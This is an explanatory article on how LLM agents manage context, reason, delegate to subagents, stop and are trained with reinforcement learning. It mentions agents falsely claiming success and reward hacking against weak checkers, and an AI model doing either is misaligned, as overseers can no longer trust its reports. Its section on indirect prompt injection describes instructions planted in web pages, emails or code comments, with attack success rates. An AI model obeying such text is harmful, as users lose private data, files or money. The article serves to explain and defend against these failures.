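There are several ways to keep the context small. Zeng and colleagues tested some of them on their tasks at 128K:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Memory files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Processing outputs in code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

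A difference of 2.7 points is only two runs. Clearing and compaction also had little chance to help Gemini and GPT-5.2, because the harness applied them only after 200,000 tokens, and runs without them averaged well below that. The clearest gains came from letting the model process tool outputs in code, which keeps most of the text from entering the context.

Clearing removes old observations after the model has had a chance to use them. The harness replaces each one with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. The agent can still see that it read `auth.ts` but not what the file contained, so it has to read the file again if it needs a detail.

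In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of a coding agent. They kept the last ten observations in full and cleared the older ones. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, this cut the average cost per task from $1.29 to $0.61, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 53.4% to 54.8%. But the effect varied by model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, the share of tasks solved fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with clearing, and to 31.4% with summaries.

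The benefit can be larger for search agents. When Xia and colleagues kept only the tool results from the last three steps, GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, rose from 65.6% to 80.2%.

Clearing old observations can reduce the savings from caching. In the 50-step example, if 84% of each step is observation and only the last ten observations remain, the final input shrinks from 103,000 tokens to about 37,500. But clearing one more observation at each step changes the text just before the last ten steps, so the model has to process about 20,000 tokens again at full price. If cached tokens are a tenth of the price, that last call costs the equivalent of about 21,700 full-price tokens, compared with 12,100 for the uncleared history. It is cheaper to clear many observations at once, and to do so less often.

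### Compaction

Compaction replaces most or all of the history with a summary. When the context reaches a set length, the harness has the model summarize the run so far, then starts a new context with the original instructions and the summary. This limits the size of the context however long the run lasts, but the model loses any detail the summary leaves out. One example from OpenAI is the reason an earlier fix failed.

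In Xia and colleagues' tests, compaction raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 49.0% and its average number of tool calls from 27.7 to 62.8. Without the record of failed searches in its context, the model rarely gave up, although 41.6% of its runs now ended without an answer, mostly because they reached a limit. The researchers conclude that compaction helps largely by making the model search longer.

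When a model summarizes its context also affects its accuracy. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. When its answer changed after a summary, the change was from right to wrong 40.4% of the time and from wrong to right the rest of the time, so summarizing still helped overall. The researchers then had models check a short list of conditions before summarizing, such as whether a part of the task was finished. On search tasks, this improved accuracy by 5 to 9 points compared with never summarizing and cut the cost per question by 30–70%.

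The saving depends on the length of the summary. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, a new summary costs less to read on the next call only if it is less than a tenth as long as the history it replaces. The summaries in Li and colleagues' search experiments were a twentieth to an eightieth as long.

When compaction fails, the agent may go on working without knowing what it has done. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which a wrong length setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving agents with only a fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns.

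A harness that preserves the model's work can greatly improve its score. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a harness that kept its internal reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. With the benchmark's default harness, it scored 62.7% and cost more. Because the harnesses differed in both respects, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from compaction.

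### Notes and memory

An agent can also write important facts to a file and read them back later. This is more selective than a summary, and the exact text survives any number of compactions. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) asked OpenAI's coding agent to build a design tool and set up four files for the specification, the plan, the working instructions and the current status. The agent reread and updated them during a run of about 25 hours, which used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Choi credits the files with keeping the work on course, but no run without them was done for comparison.

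Zeng and colleagues did make such a comparison, shown in the table. Memory files raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's by 5.3, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with them. An agent has to recognize what will matter later, write it down correctly and remember to check its notes. Anything it leaves out is lost, as it would be after a poor summary, and notes can become outdated. OpenAI's coding agent now has an experimental feature that reduces the problem of omissions. GPT-6 Astra keeps notes when its context fills up and can search its earlier contexts for details that the notes missed.

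The same files can carry information between sessions. A harness might load a project's notes at the start of every run, so the agent does not have to rediscover how to run the tests. There is less evidence for this use. Zeng and colleagues' figures come from single tasks, and *AgentLongBench* found that existing memory systems did not reliably help agents keep track of facts that change over many steps. Old notes can also mislead a later agent, which has no record of how they came about.

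### Instructions planted in observations

An observation can contain text written by someone other than the user. A web page, an email or a code comment may include an instruction addressed to the agent, for example to send private files to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

The chat template marks the text as a tool result, and developers train models not to obey commands found there. But the model receives the user's request and the tool result as one sequence of tokens, and its tendency not to obey those commands is learned rather than enforced by software. The model also can't ignore every instruction in a tool result, because a user who asks an agent to install a program, for example, expects it to follow the installation guide.

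*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some approaches worked on several model families. These models are no longer the newest, but the problem remains open. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizers held further rounds through August 2026, with scenarios that included data theft, deleted files and unwanted payments.

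A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection, because an attacker can try again. The risk also depends on the agent's tools. According to VentureBeat's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A harness can limit the damage by withholding tools the task doesn't need and by asking the user to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

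## Choosing the next step, handing work to other agents, and stopping

After each observation, the model chooses whether to call another tool, pass part of the work to another agent, or finish. It makes this choice by writing text, and most current models write some reasoning first.

### Reasoning before each action

Every token a model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so reasoning written before a tool call changes which call the model is likely to make. Suppose the repair agent has just read `auth.ts` and a failing test. If it first writes that the code compares a time in seconds with a time in milliseconds, it is much more likely to edit that comparison. Without that sentence, the agent has to work out the edit while writing it.

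In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested the effect of thoughts by removing them from ReAct's worked examples and leaving only the actions. On ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, PaLM-540B completed 71% of 134 games with thoughts and 45% without, using the best of six prompts in each case. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. On Wikipedia questions, they added only about two points. Without thoughts, the ALFWorld agents often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the house.

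*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It attributes ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples and the test task, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affect the results. Yao and colleagues did use examples of the same task type as each test game, so the thoughts in those examples may have shown the model which steps to follow as well as how to reason.

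Reasoning models depend much less on such examples, because developers train them to write out their reasoning. Yao and colleagues saw an early sign of this with smaller PaLM models. Prompting for ReAct gave the worst results of four methods on the multi-article questions, but ReAct became the best of the four after the models were trained on 3,000 successful runs. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, calls the current arrangement interleaved thinking. The model reasons, acts, reads the result and reasons again, with its earlier reasoning still in the context. This lets it reason about what the tools return, which it could not do if it did all its reasoning before the first action.

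### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

Providers disagree about whether developers should send a model's old reasoning back to it. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI recommends returning it in encrypted form. Anthropic requires the reasoning from the current user turn but removes reasoning from older turns on its own servers, and DeepSeek advises developers to discard old reasoning.

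MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored higher with earlier reasoning than without it, rising from 64 to 87 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, and from 67.2 to 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering. The later MiniMax report lists software engineering among the areas with especially large gains, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

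Li and colleagues tested eight open models on BFCL's multi-turn conversations. They deleted the model's reasoning from before the user's latest message but kept all later reasoning and every call and result. The "repeats" columns show the share of conversations in which the model made an identical call at least twice.

| Model | Success, kept | Success, deleted | Repeats, kept | Repeats, deleted |
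|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 26.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 37.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 16.8% | 22.7% |

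Deleting the reasoning severely hurt the performance of two models and made little difference to most of the others. Model size did not predict the effect. Of the three models with 32 billion parameters, one lost nearly all its successes and the other two barely changed. The result for Qwen3-8B also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that keeping the reasoning helped the same model by about 3–5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, though random variation between runs could account for much of that gap. All eight models are small by current standards, so developers of agents that use larger models would need to run the comparison themselves.

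Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, suggest why the effect might depend on the task. They paused DeepSeek V4 Flash partway through tasks, changed what remained in its context and let it continue. The agent scored 0.872 whether they kept all of its reasoning or only the latest. Its score fell to 0.760 when they deleted only the latest reasoning, and to 0.675 when they deleted all of it. But once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning made no difference. They conclude that old reasoning matters while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion. This would fit MiniMax's small gain on software tasks, where much of the work ends up in files.

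Their broader test is harder to interpret. Deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score on 80 tasks from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut token use by 63%. But nearly two-thirds of the gain came from 20 security tasks, and the coding score barely changed. Randomly deleting 5% of the reasoning also raised the average by more than five points, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

### Plans and to-do lists

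An agent can write a plan before it starts and mark off the steps as it completes them. Some harnesses provide a to-do tool that only stores the list and returns it as an observation. This puts the remaining steps at the end of the context, next to the model's next decision. A list in a file also survives compaction. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan before it begins, because the harness cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens.

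The plan in Choi's 25-hour coding run divided the project into milestones small enough to finish in one loop. Each milestone had acceptance criteria and commands for checking them, and the agent had to fix any failure before moving on. The plan also recorded decisions so the agent would not switch back and forth between designs.

A system can also separate planning from action completely. Hu and colleagues give the example of ReWOO, which plans its tool calls before executing them. This requires fewer passes through the model, but the system can't adjust the plan to unexpected results.

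*Second Thought* (2026) tested a system that runs additional reasoning in parallel while the main agent acts and waits for results. One branch prepares next steps for possible outcomes, and another reminds the main agent of earlier constraints. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of industry-grade software repairs, the full system solved 52.0% of tasks, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary agent. Removing the branch that prepared next steps left the success rate at 52.0%, but the main agent wrote 10% more tokens. Removing the reminders lowered the success rate to 48.0%. Adding only the reminders to the ordinary agent lowered its success rate to 46.0%, so they seem to help only in combination with the other branches.

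### Recovering from a failure

Suppose the repair agent's first edit fixes two of the three failing tests, and the third still fails with an error saying that a login expired too early. The agent might suspect that another function still uses seconds. To check, it searches for the function and reruns that test with the expiry time printed out. If the expiry time confirms this, the agent edits the function. If the edit breaks something else, it restores the previous version of the file and looks for another cause. Each of these steps is an ordinary tool call. An agent can easily restore files under version control, but it can't take back an email, so a harness may require approval before actions that can't be undone.

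Agents often recover poorly from errors. In the SWE-agent experiments, edits were much less likely to succeed after one attempt had failed. Agents also commonly repeat an action that has just failed. Wang and colleagues showed how missing information can cause this. Their agent went straight to editing the file when an earlier error message was in its context, but when they hid the message, it ran another command and got the same error again.

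Not all the repeated calls in Li and colleagues' table are mistakes, because rerunning the same tests after an edit also counts as an identical call. But some clearly are. When the researchers deleted only the reasoning from the first 40% of turns, the share of R1-Distill-14B's conversations with a repeated call rose from 16.8% to 66.4%. In one of them, the model listed the contents of a directory 418 times. Qwen3-8B needed six calls for one task with its reasoning intact and 410 without it, but it still succeeded, so a success rate would not show the difference.

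A harness can detect loops by comparing recent calls, then warn the model or end the run. MiniMax's M2.7 model added loop detection to a programming harness during 100 rounds of analyzing failures and changing the code. Together, the changes improved results on the company's own tests by 30%, but the report does not give the effect of loop detection alone. Other methods act between attempts. In Reflexion, which Hu and colleagues describe, the agent writes a critique of a failed run and reads it before trying again.

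### Handing work to subagents

An agent delegates by calling a tool that starts another loop. For the repair job, such a call might look like this:

```json
{"name": "run_subagent", "arguments": {"task": "Find every function that reads the session expiry time. Return file names and line numbers. Do not edit anything."}}
```

The harness gives the subagent its own context and tools, runs it until it stops, and returns its final answer to the first agent as an observation. The subagent might read fifty files, but the first agent receives only a short list. Several subagents can work at the same time.

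A subagent usually has only the information in its task description. Anthropic at first let its lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent must now specify an objective, an output format, suitable tools and sources, and the task's limits. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added guidelines to the prompt. These suggest one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each to make a comparison.

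On Anthropic's internal research test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. The team did especially well on questions that divide easily, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, so the comparison doesn't show how well one agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

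### One agent or several on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The study tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where the work splits into separate parts. Teams whose agents communicated directly with each other did 9.2% better on web browsing. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

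Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues argue that the overhead of coordination then outweighs any benefit it can bring, and that splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent with too small a share for complicated tool use. Their statistical model predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

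*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for using one agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X$ the full context, and $M$ a message that one agent writes from $X$ for another. The data processing inequality gives

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. With equal budgets for reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts.

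The inequality limits the information available to a model, but it does not determine how well the model uses it. A short, accurate message may be more useful than a context too long for the model to handle reliably. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that the experiment covers only certain models and reasoning tasks. It adds that copies of one model tend to make the same errors because they share training data and often tools and sources.

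### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a much larger team of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the agents' proof that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof settled a question open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that there were 10,000 agents.

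In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI says it launched the effort on September 1 after hearing rumors that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The agents reached their result about 88 hours later. Their work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 agents worked on the problem, each averaged about 270 messages and 13 million tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". It also reports a dispute over credit, which raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished work.

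Comparing agents on an equal token budget ignores time, which mattered a great deal in this run. The agents together wrote about 410,000 tokens per second. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to write as much as they did in the whole run. But it is unclear from this run how much the teamwork contributed, because OpenAI also used an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

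The agents' agreement was one piece of evidence for the proof. GPT-6 Astra provided more by spending another 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

### How a run ends

A run can end in several ways, and some of them say little about whether the agent did the task.

| Ending | What happens | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model finishes | It writes a response with no tool call, or calls a special "finish" tool | Whether the work is correct |
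| A checker passes | Tests or another check succeed | Whether the check covers the whole task |
| A budget runs out | The run reaches a limit on passes, tokens, money or time | Whether more work would have helped |
| A person intervenes | The user cancels the run or takes over | How much of the work is usable |
| Something breaks | A tool, the network or the model service fails | Which actions had already taken effect |

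ReAct let the model end a run with a finish action, and limited runs to seven steps for multi-article questions and five for checking claims. Only 0.84% of the runs that answered questions correctly and 1.33% of those that checked claims correctly used all their steps, so a higher limit would have helped little. Coding agents may make hundreds of tool calls, so they need far higher limits. Anthropic's research system resumes from where it stopped after a technical fault, because starting again would be expensive. A person can also correct an agent during a run without ending it.

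### Working until a goal is met

To keep an agent working until it meets a stated goal, a developer can put a second loop around the first:

```
while budget remains:
    answer = run_agent(history)
    result = check(answer, environment)
    if result passes:
        return answer
    history.append(result)
```

When the model stops calling tools, the harness now runs a check, such as a set of tests or another model that compares the work with written conditions. If the check fails, the harness adds the result to the history and starts the model again. The loop still needs a budget because the agent may be unable to reach the goal.

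Choi's coding run used a similar routine. The specification had a "Done when" section that listed the final checks and a demonstration. After each milestone, the agent checked the code's style and types, ran its tests and fixed any failures. The finished design tool worked well enough to test, though Choi did not consider it ready for production. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent reviews the subagents' findings and decides whether to start more searches or finish.

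### Stopping at the wrong time

Agents can stop too early. Xia and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 often gave up on difficult searches. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Baichuan-M2-32B reached the correct result in four calls with its reasoning intact, but after its reasoning was deleted, it changed to another directory and then stopped.

Agents can also continue too long. Anthropic found that its early agents kept searching when they already had enough results, or looked endlessly for sources that did not exist.

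False claims of success are harder to count, because a researcher has to compare the agent's final message with the state of the environment. Li and colleagues use "quiet failure" for models that succeed much less often without a large rise in repeated calls. Their checker examined the final state and the calls, so their results don't show how often a model told the user it had succeeded. Yao and colleagues saw a related problem in ALFWorld when they restricted the agent's thoughts to the current state and what remained to be done. The agent often misjudged whether it had finished part of the task, and its best success rate was 53%, compared with 71% for full ReAct.

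A separate agent can catch some errors by checking the work. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams whose coordinator checked the work amplified them by 4.4. The coordinator also divided the tasks, so checking may not account for the whole difference.

The value of a check depends on how often it accepts wrong work. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's work is correct, $\beta$ the probability that the checker accepts correct work, and $\alpha$ the probability that it accepts wrong work. The share of accepted work that is correct is

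$$\frac{\beta p}{\beta p + \alpha(1-p)}.$$

Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its correct work and 10% of its wrong work. Then 93% of the accepted work is correct. If the checker is another copy of the same model and accepts half of the wrong work, the share falls to 74%.

A weak check is more dangerous when the agent keeps trying until an answer passes. On a task that the agent gets right only 5% of the time, just one in three answers accepted by the first checker would be correct. An agent that makes independent attempts until one passes will therefore probably finish with a wrong answer. Reward hacking would make this worse. Lean is very unlikely to accept an invalid step in the Navier–Stokes proof, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement it checked matches the original problem.

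## How models are trained to use tools over many steps

A check that keeps an agent working until it succeeds can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, developers run the model on a task several times, score each run with the check, and adjust the model to act more as it did in the better runs. This usually follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate recorded runs. Before developers used these training methods, they relied mostly on prompts.

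### Prompting and imitation

ReAct used worked examples in the prompt to get a model to use tools, without changing the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues explain that prompting takes little effort to set up and adapts easily to new tools, but it uses more time and tokens in each run and is less stable on long tasks.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, adjusts a model's parameters so that it can use tools over many steps. Developers collect successful runs by people or a stronger model, then train their own model to predict the tokens the agent wrote in those runs.

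Toolformer was an early way to produce such examples without people writing them all. Schick and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a handful of demonstrations for each tool and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. Software executed every call. The researchers then kept only the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. Let $L$ be the model's prediction loss on those words, $c$ a call and $r$ its result. A call stayed in the training data if

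$$\min\{L(\text{no call}),\, L(c)\} - L(c, r) \ge \tau.$$

The comparison with $L(c)$ ensures that the result helps, not just the wording of the call. For example, a calculator result of 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict in a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The loss covers only the next five tokens and gives the nearest ones the most weight. With $\tau = 1$, those tokens must become about 2.7 times as likely on a weighted geometric average. This filter left 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculations.

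After training on the filtered text, the model beat the best comparison model of its size by 5.2 to 18.6 points on three tests of factual knowledge. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. But the filter could not work for long runs, because opening a file that becomes useful ten steps later does not help the model predict the next five tokens.

Recorded runs of whole tasks fill that gap, but they can contain bad steps. In a June 2026 study of tool calling and reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 700 multi-turn examples, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 22.7% to 15.9%. Fine-tuning on the same number of single-turn examples lowered the score only to 20.2%. The researchers suspect that the recordings presented early mistakes as correct steps, though they trained each version only once.

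Training on better recordings can produce much more capable agents. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent with 8 billion parameters that learned from 33,000 recorded runs and 21,000 pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. Across six benchmarks, the agent matched or beat systems trained with live reinforcement learning. The pairs gave it some information about what to avoid, which imitation alone does not provide.

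### Learning from complete runs

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own runs. For the repair task, the harness might create eight copies of the project with the faulty `auth.ts` and start one run in each. When a run ends, a checker executes the tests and scores the run 1 or 0. The training software then makes what the model wrote in the better runs more likely and what it wrote in the worse runs less likely. The updated model attempts the next set of tasks.

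Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) shows the scale of this training. Each update used about 25,000 runs (16 on each of 1,568 tasks), totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. During training, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

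Suppose the model makes $G$ runs at a task with goal $g$. Let $w_{i,t}$ be token $t$ of run $i$, and let $A_i$ be the run's advantage, a number that is positive if the run did better than the others and negative if it did worse. Without some refinements, the software maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}\,A_i \log \pi_\theta(w_{i,t}\mid g, w_{i,<t})\right],$$

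where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in all $G$ runs. The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for everything else. The factor $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current model's probability for a token divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. It corrects for runs that began before the latest update, and the software treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. Imitation is the special case in which the runs are recordings and both $A_i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ equal 1.

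### Why the observations are masked

The mask follows from the two draws in each step of the loop, the model's action and the environment's response. The log-probability of a run is the sum over both:

$$\log p_\theta(\text{run}) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t) + \sum_t \log E(x_{t+1}, o_t\mid x_t, a_t).$$

Only the first sum depends on the parameters $\theta$. Changing them can make the model more likely to call `npm test`, but it cannot change what the tests print after a given edit.

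The software still needs an explicit mask because actions and observations form one sequence of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each token. Without the mask, a successful run would train the model to write test reports, and a failed run would train it to assign lower probabilities to real test reports. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to build the mask piece by piece as the run grows and to have the code stop if the mask's length does not match the number of tokens. Masked text stays in the context, so the model can still use it to choose actions.

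Training a model to predict observations can be useful as a separate objective that isn't weighted by the advantage. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) includes terminal output in the loss during imitation, so the model also learns what its commands do. This changes how the agent explores in later reinforcement learning. *ECHO* (2026) adds the same kind of prediction during reinforcement learning, with a small weight. At a weight of 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2, some agents collapsed into issuing commands whose output was predictable but useless.

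### Eight runs and their advantages

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the advantage compares a run with the other runs at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the run's score, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight runs succeed, the mean is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$.

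| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect. When all eight scores are equal, each one equals the mean, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the software sets the advantages to zero. The model therefore learns nothing when all eight runs fail or all eight succeed, even if some of the successful runs took a better approach than others.

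Tasks therefore have to match the model's ability. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, all eight runs get the same score with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This probability is 0.8% for $p = 0.5$ but 66% for $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$. Liu and colleagues found that only about 20% of their tasks produced runs with different scores. They skipped tasks the model had recently solved in every run and updated the model only on the runs whose scores differed most. The two changes together made training 1.7 times as fast for single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast for multi-turn tasks.

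*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) also uses eight runs per task, and it drops groups whose average success rate is below 5% or above 95%. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead make the runs more varied. They teach the model to produce good or bad runs on request, then mix both requests within a group.

### What changes in the model

The improved system prompt that Liu and colleagues tested raised Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 22.7% to 37.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 39.4%. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, reinforcement learning produced a larger gain, from 65.4% to 77.5% with the benchmark's own prompt. But that took 6,000 training examples, and an earlier version trained on 2,600 scored only 66.0%.

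In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes individual steps. They put Qwen3-4B in the same situations before and after GRPO training, sampled 16 next actions from each version and compared the actions' average quality. They could measure quality reliably on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle for which a program can calculate the best moves, and on DeepCoder-MT, where unit tests score the code after each step. They also inserted a wrong action to see how each version continued.

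| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training made the model better at recovering from mistakes, but its typical next step was no better than before. On DeepCoder-MT, the average score for complete runs rose by 0.331, while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model also lost much of its advantage when it had few turns, and on some tasks it did worse than the original. This is a concern when actions are irreversible. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the number of turns during training. Their step-by-step results come from a small model, so they may not hold for the largest agents.

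### Credit for one step in a hundred

The objective helps explain why individual steps don't necessarily improve, because every token the model writes in a run gets the same advantage. Suppose that in a successful 100-step repair, step 12 breaks the login page and step 30 restores it. If two of the eight runs succeed, both steps get +1.73, while a correct edit in a failed run gets −0.58. Useful steps should appear more often in successful runs, so these errors in credit tend to cancel out over many runs, but that takes a lot of computation.

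One remedy is to score each turn. *ToolVerse* (2026) builds tasks with a known correct sequence of calls, then compares the runs turn by turn. This gives more precise feedback, but it requires knowing the correct calls in advance, and real tasks often have several good solutions.

Badly designed rewards for individual turns can be worse than no turn rewards at all. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a customer-service agent and found that such rewards lowered its performance by up to 14 percentage points. They then used recorded runs to measure which rewards distinguished good runs from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that exact step values helped on FrozenLake, especially with few turns, but that on BFCL, where such values can't be calculated, methods with finer-grained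 feedback did about as well as GRPO.

Xiaomi scores individual steps only when a rule can detect an error in them. For example, a malformed tool call gets no credit if the run succeeds, and a larger penalty than the other steps if the run fails.

### Slow environments

Unlike a model answering a mathematics question, an agent has to wait while packages install, programs compile and tests run. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepSeek built to run such agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In a sample from early 2026, half of the container sandboxes lasted more than 17.4 minutes, and the longest 1% lasted over three hours. One unit of the system, with about 160 machines, has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once. This is possible because most sandboxes sit idle while the model writes. About 90% used no more than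 5% of the processor capacity they had requested.

If every update waited for the slowest run, expensive chips would be idle for hours. Developers therefore update the model while some runs are still in progress and resume those runs afterwards. Different versions of the model may then write different parts of one run, so the objective needs the correction $\rho_{i,t}$. Even so, generating the runs used 43.8% of the compute for Xiaomi's larger model, about as much as the updates themselves. Grading used 12.7%.

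### Where the tasks come from

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) defines a training task as a problem, an environment and a system for verifying the result. DeepSeek used standard training methods and credits essentially all of the gains from this stage to better data and environments. This is the company's own assessment, without an experiment that separates the effect of the data and environments from that of the training methods, but it explains why developers now put so much work into making tasks.

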